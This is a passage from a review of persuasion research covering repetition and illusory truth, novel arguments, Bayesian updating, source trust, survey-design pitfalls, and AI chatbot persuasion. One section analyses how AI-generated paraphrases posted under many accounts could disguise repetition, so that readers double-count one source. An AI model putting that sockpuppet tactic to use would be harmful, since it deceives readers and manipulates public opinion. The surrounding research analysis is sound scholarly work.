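If repeating a claim raises its truth rating by 0.8 points and its importance rating by 0.2, then 0.6 points of the increase in the truth rating are specific to truth. If both ratings rise by 0.8, mere exposure is enough to explain the result. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) point out in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* that most studies of the illusory truth effect never make this comparison. The test is imperfect because a point on an importance scale may be easier to gain than a point on a truth scale.

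Even a gain in perceived truth that passes this test may produce a smaller gain in support for a policy, or none. Suppose that seeing the $15,000 figure again raises a reader's belief in it by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each point of belief adds a fifth of a point to her support for the higher minimum wage. Her support then rises by 1 point. For a reader whose view of the policy rests on something else, support does not rise at all, much as the corrected crime figures did not change opinions of Trump.

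*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports that people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times gave them an average accuracy rating of 2.56, compared with 2.18 among people who had seen them once, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their intentions to get vaccinated showed no corresponding change.

Repetition may work differently on opinions, such as "The minimum wage should be $15." In *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023), participants who had sorted statements by topic later rated the repeated ones as more true, including political opinions. The researchers found no such effect when participants had instead labelled the political opinions as opinions. Repeating a slogan may therefore make it more believable mainly to people who do not consider what kind of statement it is.

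Repetition can affect more than belief. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, review evidence that repetition also makes people more willing to share headlines and makes unethical acts seem less unethical. A campaign could benefit from the extra sharing even if nobody changed their mind about the policy.

### More repetitions, and too many

Most experiments repeat a statement once or twice, but Hassan and Barber repeated statements up to 27 times. In their second experiment, 57 Americans rated how interesting they found trivia statements. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

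| Earlier showings | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve, on which each extra showing adds less than the one before, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. The gains shrank even faster than they would if they followed a simple logarithm of the number of showings plus one. On that curve, a first gain of 0.62 would have grown to almost 3 points by the 27th showing, compared with the actual total of about 1.2.

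Nobody in this experiment was trying to persuade anyone. Repetition can backfire when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, whose participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. The analysis suggested that repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim.

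Cacioppo and Petty found in 1979 that agreement with a message rises and then falls as people hear it more often. Advertising researchers call the decline wear-out. According to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, attitudes improve over about the first ten exposures to an advertisement and then get worse. For neutral things that aren't advertisements, liking peaks at about 62 exposures. So a campaign that openly repeats a message can probably do so far fewer times before agreement falls than the trivia experiments suggest.

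Repeated news coverage is a more realistic test because it involves opinions and takes place over weeks. In *Watching the News Over … and Over Again* (Communication Currents, 2015), Lecheler, Schuck and colleagues describe an experiment with a representative sample of Dutch people. Participants read an article that presented care for the elderly either positively or negatively. Some then read three more articles with the same slant, after one day, one week and two weeks.

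Repetition strengthened the effect of the negative article but not of the positive one. It also made the effects last longer. Six weeks after the start, the researchers could still detect them among people who had read all four articles, while the effect of a single article had disappeared. People with a moderate knowledge of politics responded most to repetition. However, the later articles were similar to the first but not identical, so some of the difference may come from new details. Isolating repetition would have required another group that read the same article four times.

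### Repeating one's own view

People also repeat their own opinions, and Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, separated the effect of stating an opinion from the effect of hearing one. They put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as cutting the military budget. The students met in pairs, and each had 30 seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened. A fixed schedule determined how often each student spoke about each issue and how often they heard about it.

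Students ended up more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. Each extra statement moved them 0.09 points further from the middle of a 29-point scale. Hearing an issue discussed more often had no reliable effect, but each additional person they heard discuss it seemed to add 0.21 points, a result on the border of statistical significance.

In a second experiment, groups of three talked more freely, and Brauer and colleagues told one member either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. Each time a student expressed an opinion, extremity rose by 0.44 points in groups where that member was told to reuse arguments and by 0.14 in groups where the member was told not to. This difference reached the usual level of significance only after the researchers excluded one unusual group, so the evidence for it is weaker than its size suggests. They favor the explanation that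 people think better of their own arguments when someone else reuses them.

In conversations with chatbots, the participant typically explains a political view, often several times, and the chatbot paraphrases it before replying. If the control group talks about dogs and cats, the treatment effect includes any effect of participants restating their own position. Restatement was probably not the main cause of the effect in the gun control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, because people who discussed the issue with a chatbot that had no special instructions did not become significantly more extreme. Researchers could test for it directly by adding a group that writes out its view as often as the others do but gets no reply.

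### Whether cheap AI text makes repetition more dangerous

Propaganda has always relied on repetition, which makes claims more believable. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) argue that language models could keep showing people the same stories, because they produce text faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. They add that researchers still need to find out how this repetition would interact with everything else that shapes persuasion.

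The weak point in the argument is the assumption that producing more text means people see a claim more often. A million posts make no difference if nobody reads them. Once people have seen a claim, showing it to them again achieves little. Suppose a campaign can buy 27 million views, and the ratings in the experiment by Hassan and Barber apply. If a million people see the claim 27 times each, their truth ratings rise by a total of 1.23 million points, compared with 16.7 million if 27 million people see it once. A campaign would usually do better spending its money on reaching new people.

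AI could help a campaign more by disguising the repetition. A model can reword a claim endlessly and post it under many names. The results on paraphrases suggest that rewording doesn't weaken the effect of repetition, and different wording and names might keep readers from noticing an attempt to persuade them. Brauer and colleagues' finding about the number of speakers also hints that ten accounts might be more convincing than one account posting ten times. If repetition works because readers treat it as evidence, this would fool even sensible readers, because they would mistake one source for ten.

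None of the experiments on people described above used AI text from many apparent authors. They used trivia, headlines, news articles and live conversation. The eight-week study of repeated AI argument, covered later, comes closer. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI-run influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial agents. But the researchers set the rules for how a post changes an agent's beliefs, and they say the results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. Such a simulation can show how a campaign spreads under given assumptions, but not how much repetition changes people's minds, because that is one of the assumptions.

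### Simulated participants

Researchers might try to avoid this problem by having language models give the responses themselves. Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether four small models react to repetition as people do. Each model played a social media user and went through five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once. The model then rated the repeated post and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings.

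The table gives the change in rating, in points, when a statement was repeated.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

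Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as the illusory truth effect predicts. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so Bouleimen and colleagues attributed Qwen's result to mere exposure. Truth ratings alone would not have distinguished the two models. Repetition made Llama rate statements as slightly truer but otherwise worse, and it had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

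A researcher who used GPT-5-nano in place of people might conclude that repeating a false claim is harmless, while one who used Gemma would conclude the opposite. Neither could tell from the models' answers alone which conclusion was right. Bouleimen and colleagues call Gemma the closest match to people, but they could judge this only because decades of experiments had already established how people respond. Researchers have no such standard for choosing a model when a question has not yet been tested on people, such as whether ten AI-run accounts are more convincing than one.

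The models' ratings also depended heavily on the surrounding posts. Differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves. Larger models might behave differently, but the set-up would still not capture the effect of forgetting where a statement was read. The models had all the earlier posts in their context window (the text a model can draw on when it answers), while Hassan and Barber's participants came back after a week, when they had probably forgotten where they had read most of the statements.

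## When new arguments change minds

Repeating a claim can make people believe it more, but most of the gain comes from the first few times they see it. A new argument gives people a reason they did not have before. In the 1970s, social psychologists used this effect of new arguments to explain why groups of like-minded people often become more extreme in their views when they talk.

### Persuasive arguments theory

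Each person has thought of only a few of the many arguments for and against any position. Suppose three friends lean towards a $15 minimum wage, and each has thought of two arguments for it and one against. If their arguments in favour are all different and their argument against is the same, a conversation gives each friend four new reasons to support the policy and no new reason to oppose it. All three come away more favourable. If they had all thought of the same two arguments in favour, they would hear nothing new, and according to persuasive arguments theory their opinions would not change.

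An argument must also be acceptable, or valid, to the person who hears it if it is to change their attitude, according to Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*. They expected novelty, which they too defined relative to the individual, to matter most among arguments that people found valid. They used arguments that people had written in response to choice dilemmas, which are short stories about someone choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one.

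In the first study, participants found arguments more persuasive when they rated them as both valid and novel than when they rated them as valid but obvious, or novel but invalid. In the second, participants read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved towards the side that the novel arguments supported, not the one the familiar arguments supported.

The second study is better evidence because it measured changes in people's own attitudes. In the first, someone who liked an argument may have rated it valid, fresh and persuasive all at once, so the ratings could correlate even if novelty had no effect. Still, choice dilemmas are about invented characters, so people don't come to them with opinions they have defended for years.

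The main rival explanation for groups becoming more extreme is social comparison, in which people learn where the others stand and shift to keep up with a view the group admires. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that both processes contribute, but that arguments mainly facilitate shifts motivated by comparison. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that arguments alone are an adequate explanation.

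When everyone in a group leans the same way, the two theories predict the same result. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a group split into two camps of similar size, where their predictions differ. Social comparison should push the camps further apart, while exchanging arguments should bring them together, because most of the arguments new to each camp come from the other. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought opposing sides closer together, although their participants talked with it alone and not in a group.

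### Important, novel and plausible

Morley, a communication researcher, proposed a theory in 1987 that adds a third condition. Information has to be important, meaning that it bears on the belief in question, as well as novel and plausible. The three combine by multiplication:

belief change is proportional to importance × novelty × plausibility

Suppose each quality runs from 0 to 1, and the $15,000 figure in the minimum wage message scores 0.9 on all three for some reader, giving a product of 0.73. For a reader who already knew the figure, novelty might be 0.1, and the product would fall to 0.08. If the qualities were added instead, the total would fall only from 2.7 to 1.9. Importance also depends on the reader. The figure matters to someone who worries about rent, but much less to someone whose only worry is that employers will cut jobs.

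Morley and Walker tested the theory in the same year by giving 224 university students messages that were high or low in each of the three qualities. Beliefs changed significantly only when the information was high in all three. This fits multiplication better than addition, because under addition two strong qualities would partly make up for a weak third. It does not establish the exact formula, since a rule in which the weakest quality sets the limit would produce much the same pattern. And if the students were split evenly among the eight combinations, each group had only 28 people, too few to rule out small effects in the other seven groups.

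Health campaign designers have a practical reason to care about novelty, since most of their audience has heard the main warnings. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, participants thought messages about toxic metals and DNA damage would work because few people know about them. Their reactions to "known truths" were mixed, and one participant pointed out that school lessons had already covered the harms. However, LGBTQ+ participants responded well to messages about established harms. These are all opinions about which messages would work, and people can be wrong about what persuades them.

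To make a new argument, a campaign has to find out which arguments its audience already has. *Novelty as a Parameter for Using Arguments in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a series of health-communication studies, therefore began by asking people for arguments.

### Arguments from people who think differently

People who think alike have probably thought of many of the same arguments, so an opponent who thinks differently should have more new ones to offer. Guilbeault, van Loon and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to the Views of Opposing Others with Latent Cognitive Differences*, tested this idea on people with management experience. The main experiment, described in a 2023 draft of the paper, had 1,000 participants.

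Participants first picked four words that they associated with "leader" from each of six lists of eight. The researchers measured how similarly two people thought by dividing the number of words both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two managers who share 12 of their 24 words score 12/36, or one third. Participants then decided what to do about an employee who arrives late and makes little progress. They could ask him why and offer support, or criticise his work ethic and stress the importance of commitment. They then read an argument for the opposite choice and decided again. The argument came from someone whose word associations were either very similar to their own or very different.

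When participants knew nothing about the writer, 31% changed their decision after reading an argument from someone who thought differently, compared with 21% after reading one from someone who thought as they did. Both groups read arguments from the same pool of twenty, and each argument appeared about equally often in both. Better writing therefore cannot explain the difference of 10 percentage points, which must come from how the argument fitted the reader.

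It is less clear that novelty explains the link between hearing from someone who thinks differently and being willing to change a decision. In a side study, 200 other managers rated how novel each argument was and how likely they would be to change their decision. Rated novelty accounted for only 19% of the link. The managers did not get to change their decisions, and they rated arguments from people who thought differently as only very slightly more novel.

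Novelty ratings may also be a poor measure of what people have seen before. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports two experiments in which participants did not consistently rate information they had never seen as more novel than information they had already seen. People who call an argument new may mean that it is interesting.

Writers who thought differently from participants were no longer more persuasive when the researchers told participants how similar the writer's associations were to their own. Among participants told this, 24% changed their decision after reading someone who thought differently and 32% after reading someone similar, although this reversal could be due to chance. Guilbeault and colleagues do not expect their main result to hold for highly politicised subjects such as gun control, where readers can usually tell which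 side a writer is on from their choice of words.

### New information about a familiar politician

A 2017 experiment provides more direct evidence against persuasive arguments theory, on a subject about which nearly everyone had a view. Participants gave their opinion of Donald Trump and read nine pieces of information about his character, three favourable and six unfavourable. They then joined an online chat in which most members had a negative opinion of him. Some members were working for the researchers and discussed either information the participant had just read or information that was not among the nine pieces.

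The new information was no more persuasive than what participants had already read. Only those in the minority whose chat went over the familiar material became more extreme, which is close to the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The comparison may have been weaker than it looks. Information missing from the nine pieces was new to the experiment, but participants could easily have seen it in the news. Most had also been hearing about Trump for years, so even a new fact about his character might not have moved them much. Neither point explains why familiar material made the minority more extreme. Hearing a majority repeat familiar criticisms may have led them to rehearse their replies, but the experiment did not test this.

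### How much a new message should move someone

Bayesian models, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, offer one explanation for why new information might work on an invented dilemma and fail on a famous politician. They describe how a careful reasoner combines what she already believes with new evidence. In a simple version, her new position is a weighted average:

new position = (prior weight × prior position + message weight × message position) / (prior weight + message weight)

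The weights represent how much reliable evidence lies behind each position. (In the standard version of the model, each weight is 1 divided by the variance, so a vague belief gets a small weight and a precise one gets a large weight.)

Suppose a reader's position is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the evidence in a message points to 80. If her prior carries nine times the weight of the message, her new position is (9 × 40 + 80) / 10 = 44, so she moves 4 points. If the two weights are equal, she moves 20 points, to 60. She might believe every word of the message in both cases, but in the first her opinion already rests on the equivalent of nine such messages.

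The model also shows how people overreact when they treat a repeat as new evidence. The reader with equal weights is now at 60. A second, independent piece of evidence that also pointed to 80 would justify a move to (40 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 66.7. If she instead sees the first piece again and mistakes it for independent evidence, she also moves to 66.7. This is double counting, and she should have stayed at 60 because she had already used the information in the repeat.

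Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that the value of several people's testimony depends partly on how independent they are of one another. Readers who see one claim posted from ten accounts may therefore double-count it.

A reader who double counts every repeat moves 20 points, then 6.7, then 3.3, and so on. This shape resembles the truth ratings that Hassan and Barber collected for trivia statements shown up to 27 times. Scaled to match the total rise of 1.23 points after 27 showings, the curve gives rises of 0.64 points after one showing, 1.15 after nine and 1.21 after eighteen. The actual rises were 0.62, 1.14 and 1.08. The match suggests that participants may have been double counting, but other curves that flatten out would also fit, and ease of processing could also explain the shape.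 We can't tell from ratings alone whether participants were counting evidence.

Researchers also do not observe the weights directly. A reader who moves only 4 points may have a strong prior, may give the message little weight because she distrusts it, or may accept the evidence but refuse to change her answer out of party loyalty. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare people or topics for which the weights should differ.

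One way to separate novelty from familiarity is to ask people what they have heard before. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. In one experiment, participants were first asked how far they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed. If those who agreed more strongly had already heard most of the evidence, they should have changed their minds less. However, recalled exposure to counterarguments made no detectable difference.

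This counts against a simple version of the theory in which only people who have missed the debate can be persuaded. It is weaker evidence about novelty itself, because the AI replied to the reasons each participant gave, and someone can hear many arguments against a theory without hearing an answer to her own reason for believing it.

### Learning and party loyalty

The largest test of the Bayesian explanation comes from the 2020 US presidential election. The political scientists Broockman and Kalla had previously found that campaigns in general elections often have almost no effect on voters' choices. Voters may stick to their party whatever they hear, or they may know so much about the candidates by election day that one more message hardly matters.

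Four survey experiments with 113,742 respondents tested 291 messages. The 2020 presidential election suited this test because voters knew much more about Trump, who had been president for almost four years, than about Joe Biden and other Democratic candidates. If party loyalty made people ignore messages, it should have done so for messages about both candidates, whereas if people were learning, messages about Biden should have had larger effects.

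Messages about Biden did have much larger effects. The persuasive messages changed people's vote choices as well as their opinions of the candidates. Broockman and Kalla found that these effects came from some partisans defecting to the other side, rather than from wavering supporters returning to their own party, which would have been consistent with loyalty.

They also found that voters who read about Trump's record on one issue rated him worse on that issue, so they had not simply refused to believe the message, but their overall opinion of him barely changed. In terms of the weighted average, their view of him on one issue rested on little information and could move by something like 20 points, while their overall view rested on years of news and could move by only 4. But a loyal voter might produce the same pattern by conceding a detail and deciding that it does not matter. The corrected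 crime figures in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues had a similar result.

More informative messages were also more persuasive. Broockman and Kalla compared specific, factual statements with vague attacks, many of which came from real campaigns. One would expect this result if voters were learning. However, a specific statement can persuade for other reasons. Details make a writer seem well informed and are often more vivid than a general complaint. A reader might respond to a message full of figures even if she had already seen all of them.

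The comparison between candidates has a similar weakness, because researchers can randomise which message people read but not how well known a candidate is. Trump was also unusually divisive, so views of him could have been hard to move because people had taken sides rather than because they were well informed. A sharper test would take a little-known candidate, teach a random half of the participants a lot about her, and then show everyone the same new message. On the Bayesian account, the views of the half taught about her should move less, even though party loyalty would be the same in both halves on average.

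Together, the results are strong evidence against the idea that party loyalty stops voters from responding to information at all. They are weaker evidence about how much loyalty matters, since a voter can learn from a message and still discount part of it because of her party. Broockman himself describes voters as "quasi"-Bayesian and asks why true Bayesians would believe anything campaigns told them.

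### When surprising claims cost trust

Voters must trust a campaign to some extent to learn from it, and a surprising claim can reduce that trust. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you are more likely to conclude that he is unreliable than that he is right. In a set of experiments, Collins and colleagues found that people spontaneously lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim and gave less weight to messages from sources they considered unreliable.

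Collins and colleagues describe a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that captures both effects. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one might as well flip a coin. Let h be the probability that a reader gives a claim before hearing it, and r the probability that the source is reliable. After the source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

new belief = h × (1 + r)/2 ÷ [h × r + (1 − r)/2]

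new trust = h × r ÷ [h × r + (1 − r)/2]

The table shows the results for a reader who initially thinks the source is as likely to be reliable as not (r = 50%).

| Belief before | Belief after | Gain in belief (percentage points) | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 26 | 38% |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% |
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 2% |

A claim changes a reader's mind most when it is informative but still credible to her. If she already accepts it, it can change her view only a little, and if she finds it absurd, she mainly concludes that the source is unreliable. Under these assumptions, the effect is largest when she initially gives the claim about a 37% chance of being true. A more trusted source could succeed with more surprising claims.

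The loss of trust also makes the source's later claims less persuasive. Suppose the source first makes a claim that the reader thinks has a 10% chance of being true, which cuts her trust to 17%, and then makes an unrelated claim that she gives a 50% chance. Her belief in the second claim rises by only 8 points. It would have risen by 25 points if the source had left out the first claim.

*The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments in which adding a clearly weak argument to a strong one made the strong one less persuasive, on subjects including railway construction and health checks. People seemed to average the arguments' strengths instead of adding them. If a strong argument scores 8 and a weak one scores 2, the average is 5, which is lower than the strong argument's score alone. A chatbot that makes more fact-checkable claims may therefore become no more persuasive if the extra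 claims are weak.

An argument can be new to someone without being hard to believe. A reader who has never worked out the annual pay of someone on $7.25 an hour can check the figure of $15,000 in a few seconds. The retired accountant already accepts every premise of the argument about food stamps, so the argument doesn't depend on trust in the writer. A writer can also invent a statistic that sounds plausible, but the reader has to take it on trust, and if she finds out that it is false, she has good reason to doubt the rest of the message.

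## Measuring prior attitudes and prior exposure

How much a message changes someone's attitude depends on what they already think and what they have already heard. Measuring a prior attitude takes a single question, but prior exposure is harder to measure, and asking about it can change the result.

### Asking the same question twice

When participants rate their agreement with a policy both before and after the message, researchers usually fit a regression:

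second rating = a + b × message + c × first rating + error

Here, "message" is 1 for people who read the message and 0 for everyone else, so b is the treatment effect. c measures how closely second ratings follow first ones.

Including the first rating removes noise, since people's second ratings differ mostly because their opinions already differed. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the first explains a share r² of the variance in the second, leaving 1 − r² unexplained. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r²).

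Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has 500 people. Without the first rating, the standard error is √(2 × 30² / 500), or 1.9 points. If the correlation r between the first and final ratings is 0.8, adjusting for the first rating leaves 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 of the variance, and the standard error falls to 1.1. The study would then usually detect a true effect of 3 points, which it would probably miss without the adjustment. Matching that precision without the first rating would take about 2.8 times as many people.

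Subtracting the first rating from the second and comparing the average changes also gives a fair comparison, but it leaves 2(1 − r) times the original variance. At r = 0.8 this is 0.40, almost as good as the regression. At r = 0.4 it is 1.20, which is worse than not asking the first question at all. This happens because subtraction removes the whole first rating even when little of it carries over to the second, which adds the noise of the first rating to the noise of the second.

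Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that the gain in precision assumes a constant sample size. A longer survey costs more per person, and some people drop out. By the formula above, losing a share r² of the sample cancels the gain. That share is 64% at r = 0.8 but only 16% at r = 0.4.

### Change without a control group

A first rating also tempts researchers to report how much people changed and leave out the control group. The most predictable error this causes is regression to the mean. An extreme answer often owes something to a passing mood, a misread question or a careless click, and people are unlikely to repeat the accident. If the average and the spread of ratings stay the same, then for people who gave a particular first rating:

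expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

If answers average 50 and correlate at r = 0.8 from one test to the next, people who first answered 10 will answer 18 on average the second time, even if they have read nothing in between. A chatbot tested only on these people would seem to raise their scores by 8 points. People who first answered 90 will drop to 82 on average, so a chatbot that argued with both groups could seem to moderate both.

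People may also reconsider an issue because they were asked about it, or guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, measured how much these effects can matter. In one version of their experiments, people gave an opinion, read an argument and answered the same question again, then did the same with a second argument. In the other, each person answered once, after reading one argument or none.

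| Argument | Change in support, separate groups (percentage points) | Change in support, same people asked again (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Washington, D.C. pay federal taxes (for making it a state) | +5.6 | +9.5 |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals (against) | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Negotiating drug prices could limit access to new drugs (against) | −23 | −51 |

The differences between the designs could be due to chance for the two statehood arguments, but the difference for drug prices is much too large for that in groups of about 400. McDonald and Hanmer found more support for what they call the "opportunity to revise" hypothesis than for the possibility that people stick to their first answer to appear consistent. Someone who is asked the same question again may assume that the survey would not ask for the same information twice, and so report what she thinks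 of the argument instead of the policy.

No group in these experiments answered twice without reading an argument in between. The before-and-after figures therefore combine the effect of the argument with the effect of being asked to reconsider.

### Whether asking first distorts the treatment effect

Even with a control group, the first question could alter how people respond to the message. They might resist changing an answer they have just given, or read the message with the question in mind. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without a first measurement in six studies. The results tended to be the same, but were much more precise with a first measurement. Researchers quickly adopted the paper's advice to ask first whenever possible.

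A much larger replication did find a distortion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known experiments on each of three American samples, 13,163 people in total. One experiment told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample from the survey company Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 when the researchers measured support only afterwards, and by 6.8 when they also measured it beforehand. Across all 18 tests, asking beforehand shrank effects by an average of 20%, with a margin of error spanning about 12% to 29%.

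This is the opposite of what McDonald and Hanmer found, but the control groups can explain much of the difference. When everyone answers twice, any reconsidering prompted by the second question happens in both groups and cancels out, leaving the reluctance to change one's answer.

The evidence for such a reluctance is suggestive. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the first question. Among those whose answer had changed, half said their opinion had stayed about the same, and 11% thought it had moved in the opposite direction. The treatment effect shrank by 54% among people who judged their own change correctly, but hardly at all among those who misjudged it. This pattern would make sense if only people who remember their first answer feel bound by it. But, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, the message itself affected who judged correctly, so the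 two groups can't be compared fairly.

Putting more questions between the two ratings did not help. If anything, the effects shrank slightly more with each extra question, by about 1.4% of the average effect. Researchers with a short survey therefore need not worry much about asking the same question twice within a few minutes.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most cases, because it cut the standard error by about half. Whether this gain in precision outweighs the bias depends on the sample size. The table combines the bias with the chance error for a true effect of 6 points that asking first reduces to 4.8, assuming the same spread and correlation as before.

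| People per group | Typical total error, asking only afterwards | Typical total error, asking before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 800 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

A larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias from asking participants for their attitudes first. In the largest AI persuasion experiments, with tens of thousands of participants, the bias could well be the bigger problem. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 9.4 points. If asking first reduced the effect by 20%, it would have been about 11.8 points without the first rating. This is only a rough guide, since none of the six replicated experiments involved a conversation, and the change from asking first ranged from a 56% reduction to a 77% increase. Comparisons between two AI models in the same experiment are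 safer, because shrinking both effects by the same proportion doesn't change which is larger.

### Giving everyone both versions

Researchers can gain still more precision by giving each participant both conditions in random order and asking for an opinion after each. This works well for question wording. In a classic experiment, people say whether the government should spend more on aid described as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a version of it by Clifford and colleagues. Using both answers gave a standard error of 0.033 on a three-point scale, compared with 0.070 using only the first.

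The difficulty is carryover, the influence of the first condition on the second answer. Liu and Zhang show that the combined estimate equals the true effect plus half the carryover gap, which is the average carryover from the control condition minus the average carryover from the treatment. If both orders produce the same average carryover, the estimate is correct.

This design works poorly for persuasive arguments because people cannot unread them. Suppose a message moves readers by 6 points and the effect lasts through the survey. The groups differ by 6 points in their first answers. By the second answer, everyone has read the message, so the groups no longer differ. Averaging the two differences gives 3 points, half the true effect.

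A statistical test for carryover is a weak safeguard. Liu and Zhang created a carryover gap in the original data by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, and the standard test did not detect it. They recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that the gap should be small, and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

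### Ceilings and the distance to the message

The first rating also shows how much room people have to move. In McDonald and Hanmer's drug price experiment, 95.2% of the control group already supported letting the government negotiate prices. An argument that this would save people money could have added at most 4.8 percentage points, and it changed support very little. That result is almost no evidence of how good the argument is. The ceiling depends on the question, and asking whether people would accept fewer new drugs in return for lower prices, for example, would leave more room for support to rise.

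The distance between a reader's initial position and the position a message argues for affects how much the reader's belief changes, even when no reader starts near the end of the scale. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, define message discrepancy as this distance. Researchers have found that as the distance grows, belief change can rise in proportion to it, rise more and more slowly, or rise and then fall.

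The proportional pattern follows from the weighted average behind the Bayesian model, in which a reader covers a fixed share of the distance. To explain why change might fall off, Huang and colleagues use a model in which readers give a message less weight the further away it feels:

message weight = original weight × e^(−γψ)

Here, ψ (psi) is how distant the message feels to the reader, and γ (gamma) sets how fast the message's weight drops as that distance grows. In an experiment with 448 people, this model fitted better than three others. In one of those three, readers misperceive the position a message takes but do not change the weight they give it.

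The next table shows a message that argues for a position of 90. The reader's prior has three times the message's original weight, so with fixed weights she moves a quarter of the way from her prior to 90. In the last column, the message's weight drops by about 3% for each point of distance between her prior and 90.

| First rating | Distance to the message | Change with fixed weights | Change when distance lowers the weight |
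|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 60 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 2.3 |

Suppose two research teams test this message. In one sample, 80% of people start at 70 and the rest at 30. In the other, the proportions are reversed. With fixed weights, the first team finds an effect of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points and the second finds 13. If the teams had used different AI models, a reader might conclude that the second model was nearly twice as persuasive, even if both models had produced the same text. If distance lowers the weight as in the last column, both teams find 3.1 points.

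So there is no general way to convert the average effect in one sample into the average effect in another. Researchers can instead report the effect at each level of the first rating, then calculate the average effect for an audience with a given mix of opinions. This works only if the sample and the audience are alike in other ways that matter, including what they have already heard.

### One more dose

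Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk (2007), in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined*, pointed out that many people who enter a survey experiment have already been through a similar one in the real world. If a message resembles what politicians and newspapers have been saying for months, the control group has been exposed to it too. The experiment then measures the marginal effect of one more exposure. Political scientists call the consequences of the earlier exposure pretreatment effects.

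If f(k) is average opinion after k exposures to an argument, the effect on an audience new to it is f(1) − f(0). The experiment instead estimates the average of f(k + 1) − f(k), where k is each participant's number of earlier exposures. Suppose the first exposure moves people by 6 points, the second by 2 and the third by 1. If 30% of participants have never seen the argument, 30% have seen it once and 40% have seen it twice, the experiment finds an effect of 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points. The argument looks weak, although it had already moved 70% of the participants by at least 6 points before the experiment.

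Both numbers are correct. A campaign deciding whether to send the message to this audience again needs the 2.8, while someone who wants to know how persuasive the argument could be on an issue that has just come up needs the 6.

Druckman and Leeper (2011) argue in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* that earlier exposure should matter only if people encountered and paid attention to a similar message, it changed their opinion, and the change lasted until the experiment. To test this, they created the earlier exposure themselves.

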